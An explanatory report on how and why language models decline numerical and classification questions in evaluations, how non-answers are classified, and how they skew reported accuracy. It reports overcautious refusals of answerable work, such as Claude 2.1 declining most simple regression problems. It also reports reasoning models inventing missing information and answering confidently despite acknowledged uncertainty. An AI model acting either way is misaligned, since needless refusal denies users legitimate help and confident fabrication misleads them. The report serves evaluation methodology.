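# When language models decline to answer numerical and classification questions, and what forcing an answer does to the results

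## What it means for a model to decline a question with a definite answer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Experimenters often test a model by sending it many questions and reporting the share of replies that match an answer key. The answers are usually numbers or labels, because a program can check those without human judgement.

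A non-answer is any reply from which nobody can take a usable number or label, whatever the reason. For example, an experimenter may ask for a number and get a paragraph explaining why there isn't enough information to give one. A few non-answers in a large test have little effect on the reported score, but when they are common, the score depends heavily on how the experimenter handles them.

### Two questions and their answer keys

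In an in-context task the model must work out what to do from worked examples in the prompt. An invented numerical case:

> Input: 4, 1. Output: 9
> Input: 2, 5. Output: 9
> Input: 7, 3. Output: 17
> Input: 6, 2. Output: ?
> Reply with a single number.

The experimenter produced the outputs by doubling the first number and adding the second, so the answer key gives 14. The prompt never states that rule, and other rules fit the same three examples. If the two inputs are a and b, the formula 2a + b + (2a + b − 9)(b − 3) also gives 9, 9 and 17 for the examples, but it gives 9 for the last line. The formula is contrived, but because it fits, a reply that the examples do not determine the output is strictly true. That reply is still useless to the experimenter, who wanted the most plausible continuation.

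A classification question asks for one label from a fixed set:

> Every parcel that left the depot on Monday arrived by Thursday.
> Parcel 12 left the depot on Monday.
> Claim: Parcel 12 arrived by Friday.
> Answer True or False.

In this case the premises determine the answer, so a reply that nobody can tell would be wrong. Both questions have a definite answer for scoring purposes, because the key contains exactly one entry for each, but a model has a better excuse for declining one than the other.

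### Why the same prompt can bring an answer once and none the next time

A model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

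Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the reply to the numerical question can open with only two tokens: "14", with a score of 2, and "I", the first word of "I cannot determine this", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the reply opens with "14" about 73% of the time and with "I" about 27%. The split is about 88 to 12 at temperature 0.5 and 62 to 38 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the abstention never appears.

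The early tokens of a reply matter because every later token depends on them. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", most of the likely continuations are ways of declining. Many current models also reason at length before they reply, and the point where answering and declining diverge can then be anywhere in that reasoning.

In practice, temperature 0 does not remove all variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The paper traced the differences to the server, which processes requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers,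 and so changes the rounding, which can change the token chosen when two are almost equally likely. With the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Experimenters used to choose the temperature themselves, but some newer models don't allow it, so a single reply from one of them is one sample at a temperature the experimenter did not choose. In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offered a range from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, and recommended values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice questions. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic returns an error for any value other than the default, and the same restriction applies to Claude Fable 5.1, according to *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, records a similar error, with 1 as the only value allowed.

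How often a model would reply differently if asked again depends mostly on the question. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems with the labels True, False and Unknown. They took the problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown" although the premises settled the answer, and sent each one three more times. The model chose "Unknown" all three times on 66.1% of them. If every problem in a dataset had had the same chance of an "Unknown" reply, only 8.2% would have received three in a row. Models therefore decline some questions nearly always and others only occasionally, and the overall rate averages over both. Temperature had a smaller effect on that rate, raising the share of "Unknown" replies by at most 7.4 percentage points between 0 and 2.0.

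Whether a model declines a harmful request can also depend on the sampling settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The decision to comply or decline changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

### Abstention, refusal and malformed output

Non-answers come about in different ways, and the numerical question can illustrate each of them.

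An *abstention* is a non-answer in which the model states that it does not know, cannot tell or lacks the information, for example, "Three examples are not enough to determine the output."

A *refusal* is a non-answer given for reasons of policy or propriety. Suppose the experimenter had labelled the inputs as a patient's age and weight and the output as a dose. The model might then reply, "I can't recommend medication doses. Please consult a doctor." The arithmetic is the same as before, so the refusal is due only to the change of topic.

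*Malformed output* attempts an answer that the scoring program cannot read in the required format: "The output should be somewhere between 13 and 15."

An abstention may be evidence of what the model knows. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because the model is responding to the subject of the question and would probably have refused whether or not it could work out the answer. Malformed output may contain most of the right answer in an unusable form, and clearer instructions might recover it.

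Refusals can also come from a filter that the provider runs alongside the model. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that when the company's safety classifiers decline a request, the response still has the HTTP status code for success, with "refusal" as the stop reason and a field naming the policy area. A script that checks only for errors will therefore count the refusal as an ordinary reply.

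Papers use "refusal" and "abstention" in different ways. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "refusal" for replies such as "I don't have enough information", which are abstentions in the sense above. Others use "abstention" for all replies that decline a request, including a dangerous one.

In *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 literature survey, Wen, Yao and colleagues define abstention as the refusal to answer a query and consider three kinds of reason for a model to abstain. The query may be unanswerable because it is ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what anyone could know. The model may be too unsure of its answer, or too likely to be wrong. Or answering may conflict with human values, for instance by compromising safety or privacy.

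The survey turns this into a rule. Each perspective supplies a score between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses how to combine the scores, such as with a weighted average or a threshold. The rule is meant for people who build systems and doesn't describe what happens inside a chat model, but it does help in thinking about a particular non-answer. The parcel question is answerable and harmless, so only low confidence could justify declining it. With the input-output pairs, a model could also justify declining on the grounds that the query may not be answerable.

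Wen and colleagues also allow for partial abstention, as when a model says it can't answer and then guesses. They list five ways a reply can express abstention: offering no help, disputing the question, presenting several views without preferring one, answering cautiously with a warning about risk, and citing a lack of knowledge or certainty. For an experimenter who needs a number, the wording matters less than whether the reply contains one. A hedged reply that ends in "14" can be scored, so it counts as an answer.

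### Three rates

The non-answer rate, r, is the share of all requests that end in a non-answer. Overall accuracy, c, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all questions, so a non-answer counts as not correct. With one request per question, the share of questions with an answer is 1 − r, and the accuracy on those questions is c/(1 − r). Pan and colleagues use the same formulas for r, c and c/(1 − r), with abstentions as the only non-answers.

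Take a test of 100 questions in which a model gives 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 non-answers.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-answer rate | r | 20/100 = 20% |
| Overall accuracy | c | 60/100 = 60% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | c/(1 − r) | 0.60/0.80 = 75% |

Both 60% and 75% correctly describe the same 100 replies, but a reader who sees only one of them needs r to work out the other.

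The gap can be much wider. On one of Ling and colleagues' two sets of logic problems, the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of the problems, and its overall accuracy was 23.2%. Dividing 23.2 by the remaining 30.6 gives an accuracy of about 76% on the problems it did answer, which is almost exactly the figure in the invented example, even though this model left more than two thirds of the problems unanswered.

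Wen and colleagues use equivalent measures, calling the share of questions answered "coverage" and the accuracy on those questions "reliable accuracy". They compute both from a table that divides questions into those on which a system should abstain and those it should answer. If every question in a test has an answer in the key, the first group is empty, so every abstention counts as over-abstention, their term for abstaining unnecessarily.

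That is hard to reconcile with their own second perspective, under which a model that would have answered wrongly is right to abstain. The table doesn't show whether a model that abstained would have been right or wrong, because it records only the kind of question and what the system did.

### Confidence, and the blank in the results

Confidence is the probability that an answer is right, as stated by the model or implied by its behaviour. Calibration is how closely that probability matches how often the model is right. A well-calibrated model gets about 40 of 50 answers right when its confidence in each is 80%. Pan and colleagues note that models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for a number, while the confidence implied by how often they repeat an answer across samples is more accurate, at least for larger models.

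Wen and colleagues report that current methods for encouraging abstention typically estimate the model's confidence in a response and have the model abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold. If a model works this way, "I cannot determine this" indicates low confidence, and replacing it with just "14" loses that information. It is less clear whether ordinary chat models work this way, and researchers disagree about what an answer obtained after an abstention shows.

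When a model declines a question, the experimenter is left with missing data. Computing the average error of 100 numerical predictions requires 100 numbers, and no error can be calculated if the model replies that it has insufficient data. Comparing two models question by question requires an answer from both. If a model declines 20 questions, the experimenter can drop them, count them as wrong, or resend each prompt until the model answers.

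Preventing blank answers has become harder on some models. Experimenters could once write the opening of the reply, such as "Output:", and the model would continue from there, since each token depends on the ones before it. They could also require the model to reply by calling a tool, which is like filling in a form with a space for the number. On Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rejects both kinds of request with an error. Developers can still prescribe the format of the output and change the wording of the prompt.

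## Recognising and sorting non-answers

Before computing any of the three rates, an experimenter has to decide which replies are non-answers and what kind each one is. The easiest order is to check what the provider reports about a reply, then whether a program can extract a number or label from it, and only then to interpret the wording. This order also helps prevent mistakes, such as judging a reply evasive when it stopped mid-sentence because it reached the length limit.

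### What the provider reports

Some requests fail before the model writes anything, for example with status code 429 (too many requests) or 500 (a server fault). Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* separates these errors from successful responses. An error is not evidence about the model, so the experimenter can resend the request.

Every successful response carries a stop reason, a field that records why the text ended. Four of Anthropic's seven values matter most for a test made up of single questions:

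| Stop reason | Meaning | What an experimenter can do |
|---|---|---|
| end_turn | The model finished its reply | Go on to parse it |
| max_tokens | The reply reached the length limit set in the request | Raise the limit and resend |
| model_context_window_exceeded | The prompt and reply together filled the space the model can process | Treat the reply as cut off |
| refusal | A safety classifier declined the request | Record a refusal and its policy category |

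Re-sending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal, so Anthropic recommends trying a different Claude model. The API can do this automatically if the request names a fallback. This advice suits a product better than a test of one model, where the experimenter should leave the fallback off because a different model would answer the refused requests.

The stop reason doesn't identify every refusal. When the model itself writes "I can't recommend medication doses", the reply ends normally, and only the wording shows that it is a refusal.

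### Reading the format

A parser is the part of the scoring program that extracts the number or label. An early example shows how much depends on its rules. Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Integrating Social Determinant of Health Data*, had nine open models sort variables from public datasets into five domains, such as "Economic Stability". The prompt asked for a number from 1 to 5, or "?" if unsure. They call the "?" replies refusals, which are abstentions in the terms used here, and they call malformed output "non-response". After checking for the word "Domain:", their program applied these rules in order:

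1. If the reply contains "unable", count an abstention.
2. If it contains a number standing alone or in parentheses, or the name of a domain, take that as the label.
3. If it contains a question mark, count an abstention.
4. Otherwise, count malformed output.

One variable was the number of post offices per square mile. Llama-2 70B replied, "I'm unsure which domain", named two that might fit and asked for more information. A human reader would call that an abstention, but the second rule counts it as an answer because it contains domain names and has neither "unable" nor a question mark. The published rates of abstention and malformed output for that model and prompt are both zero, which is consistent with the reply being counted as an answer. The first rule can make the opposite mistake and discard a correct label because the reply also mentions people "unable to afford a doctor".

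Even crude rules for sorting non-answers can distinguish problems that a single non-answer rate would combine. When the prompt gave only a variable's description, the small model Gemma 2B abstained on 86% of the variables in one dataset. When the prompt also included one worked example per domain, the model never abstained, but all its output was malformed. Judging by the sample that Fensore and colleagues print, these malformed replies were blank. The abstentions might reflect low confidence, but the blank replies look like a failure to handle the longer prompt.

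On numerical questions, a parser that takes the first number it finds can record an abstention as an ordinary wrong answer. If a model replies, "With only 3 examples, I cannot determine the output," the parser records 3. A parser that accepts only a bare number will reject more replies, but the experimenter can inspect the rejects.

### Eight models under one set of categories

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, sorted replies on a larger scale. The study used five question formats, which Hung calls instruments, to ask eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. These questions have no answer key, but each requires a number or a choice, so a non-answer results in missing data, as it does in an accuracy test.

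Hung made 11,528 calls and stored the stop reason of each before scoring. Leaving out 128 calls from an open-ended interview, 11,400 should have produced something to score, or 1,425 per model. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid answer every time, and four other models did so on 98.5% to 99.5% of calls. The remaining three did worse (all figures are percentages of a model's calls):

| Category | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Hermes 3 |
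|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 91.1 | 63.3 | 37.1 |
| Deflection | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Hedge | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 18.4 | 1.3 |
| Malformed | 8.6 | 14.7 | 54.3 |
| Error | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Truncated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 32.4 |

Each reply can belong to only one of the first six categories. "Truncated" is a separate flag for replies that reached the length limit, and a truncated reply can still be valid. Hung does not define "deflection" or "hedge", so another researcher could not reliably reproduce those two rows. The table also has no row for abstentions, and some of the refusals may be replies in which the model said it had no preference to report.

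Hermes gave the lowest share of valid answers, but it refused only 1.3% of the time, while Claude refused about 14 times as often. Most of Hermes's failures were malformed output, and nearly a third of its replies hit the length limit. Hung suggests raising the limit, but that may help only partly, because the truncated replies in the pilot had gone off task before they were cut short. Hung had earlier screened the models by sending each one 50 trial questions and including only those that engaged with at least half. All eight passed, so the screen did not reveal these problems.

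The share of valid answers also depended on the type of question. When asked for an exchange rate, meaning how much of one outcome it would trade for another, the model gave valid answers 71.9% of the time and refused 8.6% of the time. The other 19.5% of replies were neither valid nor refusals, so refusals explain less than a third of the shortfall. On a qualitative scale, where the model could collect points but faced a penalty that rose in steps described in words, 92.3% of answers were valid.

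The 8.6% is also an average over eight models that refuse at very different rates, and amounts to about 206 refusals in 2,400 calls. The seven models other than Claude refused only about 27 times across all five instruments, so Claude must have refused well over half of its 300 exchange-rate calls. An experimenter who used the average to plan a new test of Claude would expect far too few refusals.

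A "valid" answer may also be uninformative. Every exchange rate that Hung could score from Claude was exactly zero, as were 96% of Gemini's. A zero might be a sincere answer or a way of declining to trade at all, and a parser cannot distinguish the two.

### Why a decline and a parse failure need different next steps

Giving the model a fixed word for abstentions can make them easier to detect. In *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for facts about ingredients, such as how much of a nutrient a portion contains. The model could return the keyword DECLINE if it judged itself unable to answer. They classed malformed output and values outside the possible range, such as a glycaemic index of 250 on a scale from 0 to 100, as parse failures. They counted "not applicable" as an answer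 where it made sense, such as for the glycaemic index of olive oil, which has none.

The program asked each question repeatedly. If n queries brought d declines and f parse failures, it had n − d − f usable replies. It accepted a value once it had enough of them and they agreed closely. The limits were:

| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Usable replies needed before accepting a value | 5 |
| Most queries per question | 20 |
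| Declines in a row before giving up | 5 |
| Parse failures before giving up | 3 |

Suppose the replies to one question are 22 g, DECLINE, 21 g, "somewhere around 20 to 25 g", 22 g, 22 g and 23 g. These include one decline, one parse failure and five usable replies. The usable replies cluster tightly around 22 g, so the program stops after the seventh query and records that value. If the first five replies had all been DECLINE, it would have stopped after the fifth without recording a value.

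Izzard and colleagues count declines and parse failures separately because they point to different causes. Repeated declines suggest that the model lacks the knowledge, so their system next tries a web search, then a human reviewer if a required value is still missing. Repeated parse failures suggest a fault in the prompt or the required format, which the experimenter has to fix because more queries are unlikely to help. Likewise, on a test with an answer key, parse failures across many questions usually mean that the prompt needs work.

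The limit on declines applies only to consecutive ones, so one usable answer restarts the count. This fits the earlier evidence that models decline some questions nearly always and others only occasionally. Five declines in a row are likely on a question that a model nearly always declines. If a model declines at random half the time, its first five replies will all be declines only about 3% of the time.

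### Judging the wording

When a non-answer contains no keyword to search for, a person or a program has to interpret the text. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, applied two sets of labelling rules to the same replies. Their prompts had no valid answer. Some asked for undefined mathematical quantities, and others asked for the value of Python code that only produces an error. Acknowledging the problem was therefore the right response, but such replies are just as hard to detect in an ordinary test.

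The first set of rules was a keyword list that included "cannot", "undefined" and "no solution". It missed most of the replies about code that named the error, such as "raises TypeError". A list restricted to phrases like "I cannot answer" would have missed even more, because such phrases were essentially absent from the replies to these prompts. Under the later rules, 29 of Mistral-7B's 50 replies on mathematics counted as acknowledging the problem. Models decline in different words depending on the subject, so an experimenter should read a sample of replies before writing the list.

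Keyword lists also fail on replies that answer and then add a caveat. Du and Hu give the example of a reply that states a result of 20 and then remarks that indexing out of range raises an error. The keyword list counted such replies as abstentions. The revised rules do not count a reply as an abstention if it gives a concrete answer within roughly the first 120 characters, whatever follows. This rule works for short replies, but a model that reasons at length and answers at the end would need a different one. The revision also handles text that has collapsed into repetition, where a word such as "cannot" can appear by accident.

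Many experimenters now use a second language model, called a judge, to recognise and sort non-answers. Du and Hu used one to apply the revised rules, then had a model check the judge's least certain labels and samples of the rest. The check found that 10 of 37 replies provisionally labelled as changes in behaviour did not qualify, and that two labels in another set of 300 were too strict. These figures are not general error rates for the judge, because the 37 replies were a selected group, a model also did the checking, and the first author read only the uncertain cases.

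An audit can also miss a whole class of errors if the definition behind its error count is wrong. An earlier model-assisted check of the keyword list covered 4,500 replies and recorded only four mistakes, all false alarms. But the same list missed most of the replies that named a Python error.

### How a mislabelled batch changes the rates

The change of rules had a large effect on one batch, Mistral-7B's replies to 50 of the impossible code prompts. The keyword list found 14 abstentions and the revised rules found 27, so the abstention rate rose from 28% to 54% for the same replies.

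Labelling errors can also go unnoticed because they cancel out. Take the earlier test of 100 questions, with 60 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 20 non-answers. Suppose the program reads eight of the non-answers as wrong answers because it picks up a stray number in each, and discards five correct answers because each ends with a caveat.

| | True labels | Program's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 55 |
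| Wrong answers | 20 | 28 |
| Non-answers | 20 | 17 |
| Non-answer rate | 20% | 17% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 75% | 66% |

The program mislabelled 13 replies. This puts the non-answer rate off by only three percentage points, but it lowers measured accuracy on answered questions by nearly nine points, because correct answers were dropped from the answered set and wrong ones were added.

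Checking a random sample by hand makes it possible to correct the non-answer rate. Let s be the share of true non-answers that the program catches, and f the share of true answers that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is r, the program will report

o = s·r + f·(1 − r), so r = (o − f)/(s − f).

Here s is 12/20, or 0.60, and f is 5/80, or 0.0625. With o = 0.17, the formula gives (0.17 − 0.0625)/(0.60 − 0.0625) = 0.20, the true rate. The sample has to include replies that the program accepted as answers, since the missed abstentions are among them. Each model and prompt needs its own sample, because a program that sorts Claude's refusals well may sort Hermes's malformed output poorly. The formula corrects only the non-answer rate. To correct the accuracy figures, the experimenter has to find and relabel the mislabelled replies.

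## How often models decline numerical and in-context questions

Published non-answer rates on numerical and in-context questions range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model on the same problems. Most models answer nearly every request for a number or a label. The high rates come from particular combinations of model and prompt, some of which produce hardly any data.

### Predicting a number from fifty examples

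Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tested whether language models can do regression (predicting one number from others) using only examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained 50 input-output pairs and one more input, whose output the model had to predict. They ran each dataset with 100 random seeds, each producing new numbers, at temperature 0.

Vacareanu and colleagues gave every model the same instruction, to provide its "best estimate" of the output and no other text. They added it because some models, such as Claude 3 Opus, explained their predictions before giving a number. In their sample prompt, an input of −2.06 has an output of −81.93, an input of −0.64 has an output of −25.33, and the model has to give the output for 1.62. Each output is a little under 40 times its input, so the answer is about 64.

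Claude 2.1, a predecessor of Claude 3 Opus, gave no valid number on 71% of these simple problems. Usually it declined to give "potentially misleading numerical estimates without proper context". Vacareanu and colleagues call this refusing. In this report's terms it is closer to an abstention, because the stated reason is missing information, although the concern about misleading someone sounds more like a refusal. Either way, the objection is weak, because 50 examples determine the multiplier almost exactly.

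The problem nearly disappeared with the next generation of models. Claude 3 Opus produced two invalid outputs in more than 1,000 runs, both on the same non-linear dataset, and GPT-4 produced none. On the one-variable problems that Claude 2.1 mostly declined, Claude 3 Opus ranked first in the main comparison, which included standard statistical methods. Both models received the same prompt, so the 71% reflects how Claude 2.1 behaved and is little evidence of how hard the problems were.

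The figure is also a share of problems, not a chance per attempt. Each seed produced a different problem, and resending the declined prompts at temperature 0 would probably have produced the same reply for most of them. Vacareanu and colleagues did not retry prompts. They skipped invalid outputs and dropped a model from the ranking on a dataset only if it had fewer than 20 valid outputs left. A model that fails on 71 of 100 runs has 29 left, so it still gets a rank, based on less than a third of the problems.

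The paper says that invalid outputs never occurred in the main experiments, but a few lines later it reports a maximum of 11 for any dataset, from Mistral Medium on a two-variable linear problem. The specific count is easier to believe than the general statement, and if it is right, the highest rate in the main results is 11%. The paper doesn't break down the invalid outputs by type, though some were empty strings, which count as malformed output.

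### The same problems under different prompts

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, built an in-context task from small, randomly generated machines that read strings of a, b and c. Each machine has three states, moves between them as it reads, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. The strings a machine accepts form an invented language that no model is likely to have seen.

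In the completion task, the model saw 30 accepted strings of ten letters and the first five letters of another. It had to add one to five letters so that the machine would accept the result. In the transducer task, each letter of a single string was followed by a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the machine would accept the string up to that point. The model had to predict the last digit.

Gupta and colleagues count any reply that they could not parse as a non-answer, so their rates include malformed output. Each rate in this table, for the completion task, covers 900 replies:

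| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings from an "alien language"; give only the missing letters | 4.4% | 99.7% | 80.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, but reason first and tag the answer | 1.9% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Machine described; give only the missing letters | 100.0% | 97.8% | 91.6% | 8.2% |
| Machine described; reason first and tag the answer | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
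| Story about rooms and portals; reason first and tag the answer | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed almost every time when the prompt asked for only the missing letters, and about once in a thousand replies when it could reason first. Both prompts posed the same kind of problem, so a lack of knowledge or confidence can't explain the difference. The model probably wrote out some reasoning anyway, a habit that Vacareanu and colleagues tried to suppress with their instruction, and the parser couldn't find the answer in it. GPT-4o's results are harder to explain, because its failure rate was 4.4% with one letters-only prompt and 100% with another that prescribed the same format but also described the machine.

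Models gave far fewer non-answers on the transducer task, where the answer is a single digit. The highest rate for any model and prompt was 5.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no non-answers. The 18 open models in the study, which received only the simplest prompt, had none on either task.

However, models that reliably answer one task can still fail to answer an easier one. To check that the models could read strings of letters, Gupta and colleagues gave them a pattern and asked whether a string matched it, YES or NO. Four of the open models failed to give a usable reply more than 98% of the time, and two of the larger ones, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, failed to do so 26% and 36% of the time. Some open models were not trained as chat assistants and tend to continue a text instead of answering it. That helps on a completion task, but after a list of strings such a model may write another string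 instead of YES or NO.

Gupta and colleagues describe their non-answer rates on the two main tasks as always below 9% or above 97%, but two rates for o3-mini, 80.2% and 91.6%, fall outside those ranges. No rate on those tasks lies between 8.4% and 80.2%, so a model given a particular prompt either answered most of the time or usually failed to answer.

Even the low rates can affect a ranking. The main results exclude non-answers, so they show accuracy only on answered questions. Gupta and colleagues printed "N/A" instead of a score where at least a quarter of the replies were invalid. They also report that if every non-answer scored zero, GPT-4o would fall from 17th to 25th place on the completion task, while the order on the transducer task would stay the same.

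The starting rank is doubtful, because the paper's main table puts GPT-4o 21st among 32 models and simple baselines. With its best prompt, GPT-4o answered 98.1% of the questions and got 74.8% of those right, so its overall accuracy was about 73.4%. By this rough recalculation from the published figures, it would fall to 24th, behind three small open models that answered every question and scored between 73.5% and 73.8%. A non-answer rate below 2% can therefore lower a model's rank by three places when scores are this close. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from 69.3% to 80.4%, so its exact rank is uncertain in any case.

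### Asking 249 models for a best estimate

In the widest survey of current models, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 249 models for the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Nearly all of them gave a number, although a model could reasonably have replied that no one can estimate this probability.

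Kauk sent the question five times at each reasoning setting that a model offers, for a total of 3,330 calls on November 6, 2026. The prompt asked for a "best estimate" between 0 and 1, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation, all in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. Of these calls, 3,220 (96.7%) returned a valid answer.

The other 110 calls were 70 technical failures, 36 replies without usable JSON, and four replies with missing or impossible values. Excluding the technical failures, 40 of 3,260 replies (1.2%) were non-answers. Kauk doesn't count refusals separately, but abstentions and refusals together can't exceed 1.2% unless a provider's filter caused some of the technical failures.

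The failures were also concentrated in a few models. Kauk left eight models out of the analysis, six because they never gave a valid answer and two because their developers could not be assigned to a region. Those eight account for 55 of the 110 failed calls. The remaining 241 models failed on 55 of 3,265 calls, or 1.7%.

The choice of parser affected the share of valid answers far more than any reluctance to answer did. In 419 of the valid replies, the model had put other text around the JSON despite instructions not to. Kauk's parser accepted these replies, but one that accepted only JSON would have rejected them, lowering the share of valid answers from 96.7% to 84.1%. A reader who saw only the lower figure might conclude that models often decline to estimate the risk.

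Kauk, like Vacareanu and colleagues, asked for a best estimate, which implies that an uncertain answer is acceptable. This wording may have kept refusal rates low, but neither study tested the same question without it, and Claude 2.1 declined despite it. The subject of the question also matters. Claude Opus 4.8 often gave no valid answer to Hung's questions about a model's own preferences.

A short pilot with the actual prompt is more useful for planning a test than an average over many models, since most models will do better than the average and a few far worse. If a model fails to answer 80% of requests, a pilot of 30 will produce about 24 non-answers, and the experimenter can fix the prompt before spending more. If the model answers all 30, the true non-answer rate is probably below 10%, because a model with a 10% rate would answer all 30 only about 4% of the time. The pilot should use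 30 different problems rather than repeat one problem.

### Recalling a number and checking one

Models decline more often when they have to recall a number they are unlikely to have memorized. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked models for three kinds of number from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. They chose these because some are written about much more than others. Newspapers and websites often repeat share prices, but few people write about a particular night's lottery numbers.

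For each fact, one prompt asked the model for the number, and two more asked it to judge a proposed answer, one correct and one altered. The altered lottery answer, for example, had two of the five main numbers changed. Davidson and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and three models from Google's Gemini 3 family. A judge model recorded whether each reply to the first prompt was a refusal or an evasion. Davidson and colleagues call all such replies refusals, but most would be abstentions in this report's terms.

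The GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more often on facts that were harder to recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined most on the lottery, less on basketball and least on share prices, and its error rates followed the same order. The two smaller Gemini models, 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite, never declined. None of the three Gemini models could reliably produce the right numbers for lottery draws before 2010, but Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer while the smaller models gave wrong numbers.

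When the prompt supplied a candidate answer, no model declined, even on the lottery questions. The models had no more information about the draws than before, but the expected answer was now "True" or "False". A guess had an even chance of being right, whereas a guess at a set of lottery numbers is almost certain to be wrong.

In two of its replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an answer without knowing the draw. In one, it wrote that it had no access to a database of results, but accepted the numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate. In the other, it rejected them on the grounds that someone had probably made them up to test it. Both reasons concern the prompt rather than the draw, but a scoring program would record both replies as ordinary answers.

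The answers to the checking questions were useful from the largest GPT-5.4 model but not from the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano. The largest model gave the right number for 45% of the facts, averaged over the three subjects. It accepted 82% of the true candidates and rejected 64% of the false ones, so checking drew on some knowledge that it could not produce unaided. Nano never gave a right number and declined most requests on the less documented subjects. Turning the numerical question into a true-or-false one removed the non-answers from both models, but Nano's judgements of the candidates were no better than chance.

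The same small model can decline classification questions very often when the prompt allows it, as it did on Ling and colleagues' logic problems, which offered "Unknown" alongside True and False. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the available labels may well explain part of the difference in how often the model declined.

### Answering questions that have no answer

A low non-answer rate is desirable only when the questions can be answered. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how often 20 models give a definite answer when they should abstain, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential information, as when a dog's owner asks for a dose in milligrams without giving the dog's weight.

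Three of the datasets are altered versions of standard mathematics and science tests. Kirichenko and colleagues took problems that give some information before the final question and made a second copy of each without that information. In an invented example, "Ana buys 7 pens at £2 each. How much does she pay?" becomes "How much does she pay?", which can't be answered without the number of pens and their price.

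The main measure is abstention recall, which is how often a model abstains on questions that call for it. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences in recall may come from the judge's errors.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a dataset of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical one. Within the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to average recall. When models abstained, they were usually right to, and the common error on these datasets was answering questions they should have declined.

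Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning and s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training, and it fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects such training targets. The models often invented the missing information. Sometimes they acknowledged in their reasoning that something was missing or uncertain but still gave a definite final answer. Allowing more tokens for reasoning raised accuracy on answerable problems but generally lowered abstention further.

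One plausible cause is the way developers reward reasoning models. If training rewards only a correct final answer, a model earns more by guessing, which is occasionally right, than by abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The stage that rewards answers a program can verify reduced abstention.

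The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and both reasoning models date from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that newer models vary. Gemini 3 Flash answered every request for past lottery numbers, including those it had almost no chance of getting right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often abstained. This is a different test, though, because past lottery draws have definite results, unlike problems with their information removed.

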